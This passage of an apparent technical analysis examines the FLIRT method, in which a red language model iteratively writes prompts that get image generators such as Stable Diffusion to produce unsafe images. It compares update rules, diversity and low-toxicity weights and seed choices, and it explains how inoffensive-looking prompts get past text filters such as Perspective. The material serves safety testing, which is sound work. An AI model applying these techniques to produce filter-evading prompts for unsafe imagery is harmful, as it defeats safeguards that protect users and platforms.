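| A, B, N, D | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| A, B, C, N | 3.9 | 4.1 |

With a weight of 1 for attack success and *w* for diversity, the two best candidates are the current list, at 4.0 + 4.8*w*, and the list in which N replaces C, at 4.4 + 4.1*w*. Replacing C with N raises attack success by 0.4 and lowers diversity by 0.7, so N enters only if *w* is below 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57.

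In this case, the search still only has to decide whether N replaces the lowest scorer. That changes if N scores 1.5 instead of 1.0. Replacing C now gives 4.9 + 4.1*w*, and replacing B gives 4.1 + 4.8*w*. If *w* is above about 1.14, it is best to replace B, even though B is the highest-scoring exemplar of the four, because N scores slightly higher and is so similar that the list doesn't need both. A search that always removed the exemplar with the lowest attack score would have dropped C and kept B and N, which are two versions of the same idea.

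With four exemplars, the general algorithm compares five lists, which takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to generate an image. The choice of algorithm would matter more with a much longer list. The example command in Amazon Science's *Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming (FLIRT) Framework (Code)* runs the greedy version for 1,000 iterations.

A tester who copies a diversity weight from one implementation to another should check how the objective is scaled. The formula above is a sum, but Mehrabi and colleagues describe the objective in their results as the average over all pairs. Averaging over the six pairs in the example would raise the threshold from 0.57 to 3.4 without changing how the rule works.

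### What the diversity term compares

The attack success objective on its own does not penalize copies. If the red LM repeats B and the new image scores 1.4 again, the copy replaces C. A second copy replaces A and a third replaces D, which raises the list's total score from 4.0 to 5.6. Under this objective, the best possible list is four copies of the highest-scoring prompt.

The diversity term makes each additional copy harder to add. With the similarities from the example, the first copy of B enters only if *w* is below 1, the second only if *w* is below about 0.31, and the third only if *w* is below about 0.13. A moderate weight may therefore let in one duplicate but stop the list from collapsing completely.

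However, the term compares only the four prompts currently in the list. A near-copy of a prompt that left the list 50 iterations ago counts as new, and so does a prompt on a subject the search has already covered a hundred times, if no current exemplar deals with it.

The diversity term also has no direct influence on prompts that never enter the list. If the list has settled on four high-scoring exemplars that have little in common, the red LM could write the same prompt in half of the remaining iterations without changing the diversity objective, because the list would stay the same. Lee and colleagues' Bayesian search penalized overlap among all successful prompts so far, so repeating a successful prompt lowered its objective.

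The diversity term can still make the generated prompts more varied, but only indirectly, because its weight applies to the variety of the four exemplars, not of the 1,000 generated prompts. Exemplars that differ from one another give the red LM more ways to continue the pattern. In the FLIRT experiments, a higher weight raised the share of unique prompts but somewhat reduced attack success.

### Scoring-LIFO

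Scoring-LIFO lets a new success replace only the last entry, as in LIFO, and only if this improves the list's score, as in the scoring rule. In the example, N could replace only D, but it scores 1.0 against D's 1.1, so the list stays as it is. N scores higher than C, but the rule doesn't allow it to replace C.

One high-scoring prompt could otherwise block the last place for the rest of the run, so Mehrabi and colleagues added a forced update. If a set number of iterations passes without a change, the search replaces the last entry even if the new prompt scores lower. They set the wait to four iterations for images and five for a separate experiment with a text target. In the example, D stays until a successful prompt scores above 1.1 or the wait ends. If N replaces D when the wait ends, the list's score falls from 4.0 to 3.9.

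If only 15% of prompts succeed, the chance that four in a row fail is 52% (0.85⁴). If failures count towards the four-iteration wait, an update is therefore often overdue by the time a success arrives, and the score of that success makes no difference. Scoring-LIFO should then behave much like plain LIFO against a robust target. The score matters more when successes are frequent, because there are then several candidates for the last place within one waiting period.

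### The scoring rule as a small evolutionary search

When its objective is attack success, the scoring rule closely resembles an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines some of them (the parents) into new ones, rates each with a fitness function and discards those that score poorly. In a common variant, each new candidate replaces the worst member of the population if the new one is fitter. FLIRT's greedy algorithm does this with a population of four and uses all four as parents of every new prompt.

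Parent texts are hard to combine because cutting two sentences in half and joining the pieces usually gives nonsense. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023), which appeared half a year before FLIRT, uses a language model for this step. The algorithm picks a few parents at random from the population and joins them into one input, and the language model continues the pattern with new candidates. Once there are enough of these, they join the population, and a selection step cuts it back to its original size. The experiments used tournament selection, which compares small random groups and keeps the winners, so a weak candidate can survive if the others in its group are weaker.

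In one experiment, Meyerson and colleagues used a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, almost the same size as GPT-Neo, to evolve prompts for Stable Diffusion. Their aim was harmless, to make the image as red, green or blue as possible. For red, the fitness was the image's red value minus half the sum of its green and blue values. The population of 50 prompts started as a random sample from 80,000 that people had written and evolved for 100 generations, or 5,000 images per run. They reset the starting noise before every image so that a prompt always produced the same image and received the same fitness.

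Over nine runs, crossover by a language model clearly beat the alternatives. Prompts that the language model wrote from a description of the task, without any parents, stopped improving early. Even randomly chosen human prompts eventually overtook them because the human prompts were more varied. Without the task description, crossover by the language model did no better than a conventional crossover that cuts and joins prompts. FLIRT's combination of an instruction with exemplars fits this result, though the goal in these runs was an image's color, which is much simpler than its safety rating.

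There is some evidence that adding exemplars doesn't always add variety. Meyerson and colleagues gave a language model one to five parents, each a six-digit string of ones and zeros, and counted the new strings it produced. It produced the most with four parents. With five, it more often copied a parent exactly. The best number for sentences could be quite different.

FLIRT differs from this algorithm mainly in the size of its memory. Four replacements can renew its entire list of four, whereas a population of 50 can keep several families of prompts at once. Evolutionary algorithms with small populations tend to converge prematurely, meaning that all members become alike before the search has explored much. Meyerson and colleagues state that a language model doesn't solve this problem.

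For one task, changing the sentiment of a sentence, they used a population designed to stay varied. They divided the range of possible distances from the original sentence into 30 sections and kept only the best candidate in each. A strong candidate could then displace only candidates at a similar distance. In FLIRT, one strong prompt and its variants can displace all four exemplars unless the diversity weight is high enough to prevent it.

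### Showing the scores to the language model

Neither method shows the language model how good each example is. A month after FLIRT, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented a method that does, OPRO (optimization by prompting), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. It uses one language model to search for the instruction that helps a second one solve the most tasks, such as school math problems. At each step, the first model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best, along with three sample problems and a request for a new instruction that scores higher. It writes eight, and the best 20 of the old and new instructions go into the next step.

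Keeping the best 20 follows the same selection rule as FLIRT's greedy algorithm, but with a longer list. Yang and colleagues also tested whether showing the scores helps, using two tasks and one pair of models and repeating each run three times. When they hid the scores but kept the order, the search found worse instructions.

Sorting the examples from worst to best also gave better final results than the reverse or a random order, and reached them faster. Yang and colleagues suggest that the examples nearest the end of the input influence a language model most. Meyerson and colleagues found a related effect in the experiments with ones and zeros, where parents sorted by rising fitness led to fitter offspring than the same parents sorted by falling fitness.

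FLIRT doesn't sort its exemplars by score. FIFO and LIFO put the newest successful prompt last, whatever its score, and that position probably has the most influence. Under the scoring rule, a new prompt takes the position of the one it replaces. In the example, the list A, B, N, D has scores of 0.9, 1.4, 1.0 and 1.1, so the best exemplar, B, is second. Sorting the list would take almost no computation and might raise attack success, but it could also make the red LM copy the best exemplar more often. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report testing this.

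It's less clear that FLIRT would gain from showing the scores. A model has to understand the scores to use them, and OPRO's optimizers included GPT-4 and the largest version of Google's PaLM 2. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated the method with Gemini-Pro and three LLaMA-2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and its subtitle refers to "the limitations of small-scale LLMs as optimizers". Even the smallest of these models is more than twice the size of GPT-Neo. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) distinguishes two ways such methods can fail, with the model either misunderstanding the structure of the problem or making errors in carrying out the solution. FLIRT's red LM has an easier task, because it only has to write another prompt like the four it was given, while the update rule does the optimizing.

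The three methods compare as follows:

| | FLIRT, scoring rule | Language model crossover, image prompts | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in memory | 4 | 50 | 20 |
| Examples in each input | All 4 | A random selection | All 20 |
| Scores in the input | No | No | Yes |
| Order of examples | By place of the replaced exemplar | Random | Worst to best |
| New candidates per round | 1 | 50 | 8 |

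OPRO also repeated itself when Yang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a language model stick more closely to its most likely words. The search often stayed on the same instruction for tens of steps. When they raised the temperature too far, the model ignored the earlier instructions. OPRO's input also includes an explicit request for a text that differs from the previous ones, whereas FLIRT's instructions only describe the kind of prompt to write.

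OPRO succeeds partly by converging. Yang and colleagues describe how, after the search finds a much better instruction, the model writes variations of it that gradually push weaker instructions out of the list. The average score then jumps. This suits OPRO because its user needs only one good instruction. But a developer testing an image generator needs many different failures, and the same process would fill the exemplar list with versions of the first prompt that worked well.

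## Attack success and diversity under each rule

Mehrabi and colleagues ran every update rule against all five targets, once with each of their three seed sets, and averaged the three runs. Each cell in the table below gives attack success, followed by the unique share in brackets, both in percent. In these runs, the scoring rule optimized only attack success, not diversity or low toxicity. SFS has no update rule and draws its exemplars from a fixed pool.

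| Target | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | LIFO | FIFO | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | 85.2 (57.1) | 69.7 (97.3) | 63.1 (94.2) | 54.2 (40.3) | 33.6 (97.8) |
| Weak | 79.4 (71.6) | 68.2 (97.1) | 61.3 (96.6) | 61.6 (46.9) | 34.4 (97.3) |
| Medium | 90.8 (30.8) | 56.3 (95.1) | 49.8 (96.8) | 54.7 (66.8) | 23.9 (98.7) |
| Strong | 84.6 (38.1) | 41.8 (91.9) | 38.8 (96.3) | 67.3 (33.3) | 18.6 (99.1) |
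| Max | 41.0 (88.8) | 34.6 (96.8) | 33.3 (97.2) | 46.7 (47.3) | 14.1 (98.0) |

The scoring rule had the highest success rate on four targets, and FIFO had the highest on the safest target, the max setting. These two rules also produced the most duplicates. Depending on the target, 11% to 69% of the scoring rule's prompts and 33% to 67% of FIFO's were copies of earlier prompts in the same run. For LIFO, Scoring-LIFO and SFS, the share never exceeded about 8%.

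Under the scoring rule, higher success rates mostly came with less variety. The success rate was highest and the unique share lowest on the medium setting, while the max setting had the lowest success rate and the highest unique share. The 90.8% success rate therefore includes many repeated discoveries.

Scoring-LIFO slightly beat plain LIFO on every target, by 6.5 to 6.9 percentage points on the first three, 3.0 on the strong setting and 1.3 on the max setting. This fits the expectation that forced updates make the two rules behave alike when successes are rare.

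### The spread between seed sets

Mehrabi and colleagues also published the standard deviation of attack success over the three seed sets, in percentage points:

| Target | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | LIFO | FIFO | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 14.2 |
| Weak | 6.5 | 13.8 | 20.2 | 31.5 | 16.3 |
| Medium | 7.6 | 14.5 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 10.7 |
| Strong | 1.9 | 20.3 | 17.2 | 26.7 | 10.7 |
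| Max | 11.9 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 21.4 | 9.9 |

Each average comes from only three runs, so many of the differences between rules are uncertain. FIFO leads scoring by 5.7 points on the max setting, but the standard deviations are 21.4 and 11.9, so these runs don't show that FIFO is better there. Scoring-LIFO's small lead over LIFO is also uncertain, although Scoring-LIFO is ahead on all five targets.

Other differences are large enough to take seriously. The scoring rule beat SFS by 51.6 points on plain Stable Diffusion, and it beat Scoring-LIFO by 34.5 points on the medium setting and 42.8 on the strong one. Its leads over Scoring-LIFO on the first two targets, 15.5 and 11.2 points, are less certain.

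Each seed set ran only once per rule and target, so the standard deviations reflect both the choice of seeds and chance. The unique share has no standard deviations, but it may vary just as much.

### How many different prompts succeeded

Mehrabi and colleagues don't report how many different prompts produced an unsafe image, but the two published percentages set limits on the number. Let *S* be attack success, *U* the unique share and *D* the number of different successful prompts, all as percentages of the prompts written. Then

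*U* − (100 − *S*) ≤ *D* ≤ the smaller of *U* and *S*

For example, the search using the scoring rule on plain Stable Diffusion produced 571 different prompts per 1,000 attempts, and 148 of the 1,000 attempts failed. At most 148 of the different prompts could have failed every time, so at least 423 succeeded at least once. The upper limit is 571, the total number of different prompts. When *S* is smaller than *U*, the upper limit is the number of successes instead.

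The limits apply to each of the three runs, so they also apply to the averages. The ranges below are calculated from the published averages and given per 1,000 prompts. Where the formula gives a negative lower limit, the table shows only the upper limit.

| Target | Scoring | Scoring-LIFO | LIFO | FIFO | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | 423–571 | 670–697 | 573–631 | up to 403 | 314–336 |
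| Weak | 510–716 | 653–682 | 579–613 | 85–469 | 317–344 |
| Medium | 216–308 | 514–563 | 466–498 | 215–547 | 226–239 |
| Strong | 227–381 | 337–418 | 351–388 | 6–333 | 177–186 |
| Max | 298–410 | 314–346 | 305–333 | up to 467 | 121–141 |

Scoring-LIFO found more distinct successful prompts than the scoring rule on plain Stable Diffusion and the medium setting, despite its lower success rate. The difference on the medium setting was at least 206 per 1,000. The ranges overlap on the weak, strong and max settings, so the published figures don't show which rule found more there.

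Plain LIFO also found clearly more than scoring did on the medium setting. On plain Stable Diffusion, the two ranges are only 2 apart (571 and 573), too close to count as a difference.

FIFO's ranges are wide because it had many failures as well as many repeats. Even so, FIFO found fewer different successful prompts than LIFO on the strong setting (at most 333, against at least 351), although it succeeded more often (67.3% against 38.8%). At least 340 of FIFO's 673 successes there were repeats. For the scoring rule on the medium setting, at least 600 of 908 successes were repeats.

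These ranges count different wordings. Some later projects count distinct strategies instead, which comes closer to the number of separate weaknesses.

### Why copies fill the list

Mehrabi and colleagues attribute the scoring rule's low diversity to the red LM learning one strong prompt and then repeating it or writing similar ones. Research on repetition in language models supports this explanation, though none of it tested FLIRT.

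In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the input of a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, and measured how likely the model was to produce each token again. After a single earlier occurrence, the probability rose for more than 90% of the tokens, and it kept rising with further repetitions until it levelled off. They call this the self-reinforcement effect.

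The effect was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned high probability, and Xu and colleagues note that a model's own output tends to be like this. This may matter for FLIRT, because each success that enters the list replaces an existing entry with text the red LM generated. Under scoring or FIFO, such text can eventually fill the whole list, but LIFO and Scoring-LIFO keep three human-written seeds that the red LM may be less likely to copy.

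Larger models show the effect too. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested two families of models ranging from 125 million to 65 billion parameters, including one the size of GPT-Neo. Repeating a sentence ten times made it much more likely in every model, even when the sentence was random words. In one example, repeating a short sentence raised the probability of its last word from 0.03 to almost 1. FLIRT's exemplar list has room for only four copies, so the effect there is probably smaller than after ten.

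Yan and colleagues then replaced most of each sentence with random words and kept only one or a few words the same. The shared words still became more likely. For two neighbouring words, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other words separated them, it rose to about 0.2. Exemplars that share only a phrase may therefore make the red LM more likely to repeat that phrase. The resulting prompts can be nearly the same even if they all count as unique.

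These findings suggest how a scoring run could collapse. Once a copy of a strong prompt has displaced a weaker exemplar, the list contains that prompt twice, which makes a third copy more likely. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that when repetition came from in-context examples, the model started with low confidence in the repeated text and became more confident with each cycle. A single duplicate may therefore do little harm, but the second and third could lock the list into repeating that prompt. Mehrabi and colleagues don't publish the exemplar lists from their runs, so this sequence is an inference.

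Xu and colleagues suggest that random sampling methods such as top-k and top-p reduce repetition, partly because a random choice can break the loop. FLIRT used both and still had a unique share of only 30.8%. One reason could be that a chance deviation in one prompt leaves the copies in the list, so the next iteration starts from the same repetitive input.

FIFO can collapse in the same way. Scoring tends to repeat prompts that work well, but FIFO admits every success, so the prompt it ends up repeating may work only half the time. This would explain why FIFO had both a lower success rate and a lower unique share than scoring on plain Stable Diffusion.

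If so, FIFO's success rate should depend heavily on which prompt happens to take over. Results from separate runs, with Stable Diffusion's image filter on and only the first seed set, fit this idea. FIFO succeeded 80.9% of the time against the weak setting, with a unique share of 5.8%, or at most 58 different prompts. Against the medium setting, it succeeded only 17.3% of the time. The medium setting is safer, but no other rule's success rate dropped this much.

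### Losing the seeds and keeping them

Mehrabi and colleagues expected FIFO's prompts to drift and become less successful once the seeds were gone. Research on iterated learning, in which a learner's output becomes the next learner's input, suggests where such drift leads. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), GPT-4 made a prediction, a statistical formula generated new data from it, and these data went into the next input. If the model behaves like a Bayesian reasoner, a long chain of these steps should end with answers that reflect the model's prior beliefs, whatever the first input was. The experiments used such chains to identify those beliefs.

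Unlike this procedure, FIFO returns only successful prompts to the input and keeps the same instruction throughout. By analogy, its prompts should drift towards what the red LM tends to generate anyway, within the range the classifiers flag as unsafe. This is again an inference, since nobody has measured subject drift in the FLIRT runs.

On average, the drift doesn't seem to have reduced FIFO's success much. FIFO fell behind LIFO only on plain Stable Diffusion. The two were level on the weak setting, and FIFO was ahead on the other three, by 28.5 points on the strong setting. The standard deviations are large, so the exact differences are unreliable, but the results don't support a general claim that losing the seeds makes a search less successful.

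Keeping the seeds may even be a disadvantage against safer targets. LIFO's success rate fell steadily from 63.1% on plain Stable Diffusion to 33.3% on the max setting, and Scoring-LIFO's fell from 69.7% to 34.6%. Both rules keep three seeds even if they don't work against the target, whereas FIFO and scoring can replace them with prompts that have already succeeded against it. FIFO and scoring show no steady decline, although scoring's success rate dropped sharply on the max setting.

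LIFO's fixed seeds seem to protect its diversity, since its unique share was at least 94.2% in the main experiments. Its dependence on those seeds may also be why its standard deviation exceeds 20 points on the first three targets.

### The influence of the last place

LIFO and Scoring-LIFO change only the last example in the list, so it matters how strongly a language model responds to that position. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) tested this by having OPT-6.7B solve a classification task with four examples, the same number FLIRT uses, in all 24 possible orders. Examples closer to the end had more influence, but the difference between the first and last positions was only about 2%.

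Other tasks are more sensitive to order. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering the examples changed accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15% in either direction. Newer models may be less affected. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the models attended more to later examples, but with twelve examples, order made no difference to the average result because other parts of the network offset this bias.

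These experiments all measured whether a model gave the right answer, while the red LM has to write a new sentence. If the last place has extra influence here too, a single successful prompt in that place could have more than a quarter of the input's influence. That would help explain why LIFO and Scoring-LIFO beat SFS by so much with only one changing exemplar. But the three human-written seeds may instead account for most of their success.

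An experiment could separate these explanations. *Order Matters* (2025) distinguishes the effect of reordering a fixed set of examples from the effect of changing the set while keeping a fixed order. To test the effect of order in FLIRT, one could shuffle each exemplar list from a finished run and count the successes. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report such a test.

### The diversity weight

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the diversity objective by keeping the weight of attack success at 1 and gradually raising the weight of diversity. This increased the unique share but lowered attack success. They published the results as curves, including for the medium and max settings, and concluded that a tester can use the diversity weight to balance attack success against diversity.

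Trading attack success for diversity is worthwhile if it raises the lower limit on different successful prompts, *U* + *S* − 100. A one-point gain in unique share therefore offsets a one-point loss in attack success. On plain Stable Diffusion, the two add up to 142.3 under the scoring rule and 167.0 under Scoring-LIFO. A diversity weight would have to raise the scoring rule's sum by 24.7 points to match Scoring-LIFO's lower limit, for example with a unique share of 95% and a success rate of 72%.

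A diversity weight could add far more on the medium setting than on the max setting. On the max setting, scoring already had a unique share of 88.8%. If the weight raised this to 100% without lowering the success rate, the search would find 410 different successful prompts per 1,000, compared with 298 to 410 without it. On the medium setting, the same change would give 908 instead of 216 to 308. In practice, the weight would probably lower the success rate somewhat, and a unique share of 100% isn't realistic because the diversity term compares only the four exemplars.

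### Detailed and brief seeds

The remaining experiments with image targets used one run per condition, almost always with the first seed set. Results varied so much between runs in the main experiments that small differences here mean little.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested how the level of detail in the seeds affects attack success, using the scoring rule against plain Stable Diffusion. The success rate was 93.2% with a detailed instruction and detailed exemplars (the first seed set). It fell to 79.3% with briefer exemplars and the same instruction, and to 69.5% when they shortened the instruction as well (the second seed set).

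The average over all three sets was 85.2%, so the third set must have reached about 92.9%, close to the first. Most of that cell's 13.5-point standard deviation therefore comes from the brief set.

Detailed seeds didn't help against every target. On the medium setting, the first seed set had a success rate of 82.0% and all three sets averaged 90.8%, so the other two averaged 95.2%. Since neither of those two could exceed 100%, both must have been above 90%. The brief seeds therefore did better than the detailed ones by at least 8 points. On the strong setting, the first set reached 86.8% and the other two averaged 83.5%, so detail made little difference.

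Under the scoring rule, better prompts replace the seeds on the list, which could explain why seed style doesn't have a consistent effect. Repetition could also explain it. If a run with brief seeds kept repeating one prompt that worked almost every time, its success rate would be high whatever the quality of the seeds. The unique share for each seed set would help settle this, but only the average across sets is available.

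### Seeds that don't produce unsafe images

In another test, Mehrabi and colleagues wrote five sets of seeds, each with zero to four prompts that made Stable Diffusion produce unsafe images. The other seeds described everyday, mildly suggestive or mildly violent scenes. They used the same instruction, a request for violent and inappropriate content, with all five sets.

Scoring and Scoring-LIFO succeeded more than 40% of the time even with no unsafe seeds. Scoring exceeded 90% with two unsafe seeds, so the other two could add little to its success rate. A tester who uses the scoring rule may therefore need only a few effective seeds, at least against a target without safety features.

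The result for Scoring-LIFO is more surprising, because three of its four exemplars stayed harmless throughout the run. Either the one changing exemplar had a strong influence, or the instruction was enough to make the red LM write prompts that led to unsafe images. A run with the same instruction and four fixed, harmless exemplars would show which explanation is correct.

Many of the generated prompts also shared little wording with the seeds, as measured by ROUGE-L overlap. For comparison, Mehrabi and colleagues made 1,000 variants of the seeds by replacing words, removing sentences and adding information, and these stayed much closer to the originals. This baseline is easy to beat because such edits keep most of a sentence by design.

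### BLOOM and Falcon as the red LM

The scoring rule was still the most successful overall when another red LM replaced GPT-Neo, and Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the main pattern holds. Diversity under scoring was much less consistent across models. With BLOOM (3 billion parameters), the unique share fell to 3.9% on one target, or 39 different prompts in 1,000. With Falcon (7 billion), it often stayed above 90%.

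Falcon's results on the two safest targets show how much a single rule can vary. The ranges are again arithmetic from the published percentages.

| Rule | Strong: success (unique) | Different successes per 1,000 | Max: success (unique) | Different successes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 76.4 (97.3) | 737–764 | 77.1 (34.0) | 111–340 |
| Scoring-LIFO | 41.9 (95.9) | 378–419 | 40.6 (90.4) | 310–406 |
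| LIFO | 56.3 (78.2) | 345–563 | 39.1 (92.1) | 312–391 |
| FIFO | 55.0 (64.5) | 195–550 | 53.6 (83.0) | 366–536 |
| SFS | 15.8 (99.4) | 152–158 | 15.0 (100.0) | 150 |

Against the strong setting, scoring had the highest success rate and almost no repeats, so there was no trade-off between success and diversity. It found at least 737 different successful prompts per 1,000, more than any rule with GPT-Neo in the main experiments. With the same red LM and seeds, scoring had nearly the same success rate against the max setting, but its unique share fell to 34.0%, and FIFO found more different successful prompts. LIFO also repeated prompts against the strong setting, where its unique share was 78.2%, so fixed seeds don't always prevent repetition.

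A larger red LM may be better at writing variations, but size alone doesn't protect against collapse. Yan and colleagues found that larger models responded more strongly to repeated words. Falcon also didn't always succeed more often than GPT-Neo. Under the scoring rule and with the same first seed set, GPT-Neo's success rate was 86.8% on the strong setting, compared with 76.4% for Falcon, but on the max setting it was 36.2%, compared with 77.1% for Falcon. A developer who changes the red LM or the target should therefore check the unique share again, even if the success rate looks the same.

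Successful prompts often work on other targets too. Of the prompts found with the scoring rule that succeeded against plain Stable Diffusion, 93.8% also produced unsafe images on the weak setting and 54.7% on the max setting, though these percentages may count the same prompt many times.

### Is SFS a fair baseline?

All four update rules had higher success rates than SFS on every target in the main experiments. For the SFS runs, Mehrabi and colleagues had the red LM write 1,000 prompts from the instruction alone and generated an image from each. They then drew exemplars from this pool, using the sum of the Q16 and NudeNet probabilities as the score and a temperature of 0.1, and had the red LM write another 1,000 prompts. The results include only the second 1,000.

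An SFS run therefore needed 2,000 images, twice as many as a FLIRT run. On plain Stable Diffusion, it found 314 to 336 different successful prompts in the second half, or 157 to 168 per 1,000 images over the whole run. The pool probably contained some successes too, which would raise these figures, but Mehrabi and colleagues don't report how many. The extra 1,000 images would also matter less in a longer run, because one pool can supply exemplars for any number of new prompts.

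SFS had two other disadvantages. Its exemplars all came from the red LM, while FLIRT started with four prompts that people had written to produce unsafe images. Mehrabi and colleagues partly attribute SFS's low success rate to this difference. SFS also drew from a pool 500 times smaller than the half a million questions in the original chatbot experiments, so it had far fewer strong exemplars to choose from.

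The comparison therefore mixes two differences, the human-written seeds and the feedback from new prompts. The test with harmless seeds suggests that the seeds account for a good part of the gap. Without unsafe seeds, scoring and Scoring-LIFO reached just over 40% on plain Stable Diffusion, not far above the 33.6% that SFS averaged over its three instructions.

Mehrabi and colleagues' results show that FLIRT as a whole beats this version of SFS, but not how much of the improvement comes from updating the exemplars. Two runs they don't report would make the comparison more informative. One would keep the four human-written seeds in place for all 1,000 iterations, to show how much success they bring without feedback. The other would add the seeds to the SFS pool.

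The advantage is also smaller when repeated prompts don't count. On the medium setting, the scoring rule's success rate was 90.8% and that of SFS was 23.9%. But scoring found 216 to 308 different successful prompts and SFS found 226 to 239, so SFS may have found just as many, though it used twice as many images. Scoring-LIFO and LIFO each found at least 466 on that target, about twice as many as SFS.

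When the target was a text model (GPT-Neo, the same model as the red LM), 9.9% of SFS's prompts drew toxic replies. For the four update rules, the rate ranged from 38.8% with FIFO to 52.4% with Scoring-LIFO.

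## Toxicity of the prompts and the test of text filters

The success rates so far count every prompt that led to an unsafe image, including offensive ones that a text filter would reject. A developer who also wants to test the filter needs inoffensive prompts that still produce unsafe images. Ordinary users may write such prompts by accident.

### Inoffensive prompts written by people

In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) call such prompts implicitly adversarial, meaning that the text seems safe but the image is unsafe for reasons that aren't obvious. They collected these prompts through a public contest in 2023. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They could submit any harmful image with its prompt. Five professional raters judged each submission, and the participant earned 0.2 points for every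 rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe. A multiplier rewarded participants whose prompts covered a wide range of subjects and failures.

In the first round, 88 people submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and images, and one of them submitted 37% of the pairs. Participants were trying to write prompts that looked safe, but nearly half of the prompts (47.6%) were unsafe under the analysis's rule, which treats a prompt as unsafe unless at least three raters called it safe. The published counts imply that only about 31% of the submissions combined a safe prompt with an unsafe image.

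Quaye and colleagues also ran five proprietary text classifiers on the prompts. The classifiers missed 69% of the prompts that the raters considered unsafe, and 86.7% of those missed prompts had led to unsafe images. The raters often inferred a prompt's meaning from context, which the classifiers didn't detect. Seven image classifiers missed only 14% of the images that the raters considered unsafe, so for prompts like these, checking the finished image is far more reliable than checking the text.

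### FLIRT with a low-toxicity weight

Mehrabi and colleagues tested whether FLIRT could find inoffensive prompts automatically. They ran the scoring rule with the first seed set, keeping the weight on attack success at 1 and setting the weight on low toxicity to 0 or 0.5. They again counted a prompt as toxic if its Perspective score was above 0.5.

| Target | Attack success, weight 0 | Attack success, weight 0.5 | Toxic prompts, weight 0 | Toxic prompts, weight 0.5 |
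|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | 93.2% | 53.6% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| Weak | 84.7% | 98.2% | 43.6% | 0.0% |
| Medium | 82.0% | 72.7% | 11.5% | 0.4% |
| Strong | 86.8% | 70.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Max | 36.2% | 21.6% | 18.8% | 1.8% |

The weight reduced the share of toxic prompts on every target. Attack success fell by 39.6 percentage points on plain Stable Diffusion but rose by 13.5 points on the weak setting.

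A developer with a text filter needs to know how many prompts would pass the filter and still succeed. The table doesn't give this number, but it sets limits. If *S* is attack success and *T* the share of toxic prompts, the share of prompts that are both inoffensive and successful lies between *S* − *T* and the smaller of *S* and 100 − *T*. For a filter that blocks exactly the prompts Perspective scores above 0.5, the limits are:

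| Target | Inoffensive successes, weight 0 | Inoffensive successes, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-4 | 10.5–17.3% | 46.9–53.6% |
| Weak | 41.1–56.4% | 98.2% |
| Medium | 70.5–82.0% | 72.3–72.7% |
| Strong | 85.6–86.8% | 69.5–70.0% |
| Max | 17.4–36.2% | 19.8–21.6% |

On plain Stable Diffusion, the weight lowered the overall success rate but multiplied the number of inoffensive successes by at least 2.7. It also helped on the weak setting but made the search worse on the strong one. On the other two settings, the ranges overlap.

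### Why the cost varies

Without the weight, most of the prompts for plain Stable Diffusion were toxic. Nothing stops this model from following an explicit description, so the search could succeed with offensive wording. Penalizing that wording removed many of the most effective prompts.

Even without the weight, the search produced fewer toxic prompts against the safer targets, with the share falling to 1.2% on the strong setting. These targets steer the image away from a list of unwanted concepts, which may make prompts that name those concepts less effective. The max setting was an exception, with 18.8% of prompts toxic. Successes were rare there, so the explicit seeds may have stayed in the exemplar list for longer.

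The strong setting is harder to explain, because success fell by 16.8 points although there were hardly any toxic prompts to remove. This may be because the objective uses the toxicity score itself, not the 0.5 threshold. A prompt with a toxicity of 0.1 scores 0.15 higher on the objective than one with 0.4, although both count as inoffensive. The search could therefore have replaced effective exemplars with weaker ones that sounded milder. Chance could also have contributed, since there was only one run per weight and target. But without the weight, success rates on this target differed little between the three seed sets, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

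On the weak setting, a penalty for offensive wording shouldn't in itself produce more unsafe images. The run may have found an inoffensive prompt that worked nearly every time and then repeated it. The BLOOM run with only 39 different prompts was also on this target, and it succeeded 86.6% of the time. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report the share of unique prompts for the low-toxicity runs, so the 98.2% could come from hundreds of different prompts or only a few.

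One chart does show success, diversity and toxicity together, for the methods compared on plain Stable Diffusion with the first seed set. It shows toxicity only as a color from blue to red, so readers can't get the missing numbers from it. They also tested no weights between 0 and 0.5. A smaller weight might have removed most of the toxic prompts with less harm to the other results.

### What a Perspective score measures

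Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built the Perspective API to help websites moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. An image description isn't part of a discussion, so a low toxicity score doesn't show that the description is harmless. Mehrabi and colleagues used the toxicity score, although Perspective also has a score for sexually explicit text, which would be closer to what an image service has to block.

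Perspective rates only 1.5% of the I2P prompts from real users as toxic, but *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) found that the prompt filter of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, would have blocked 34%. A filter designed for image prompts can be much stricter than Perspective, so it might also block some of the 93.3% of FLIRT's prompts on plain Stable Diffusion that were not rated toxic.

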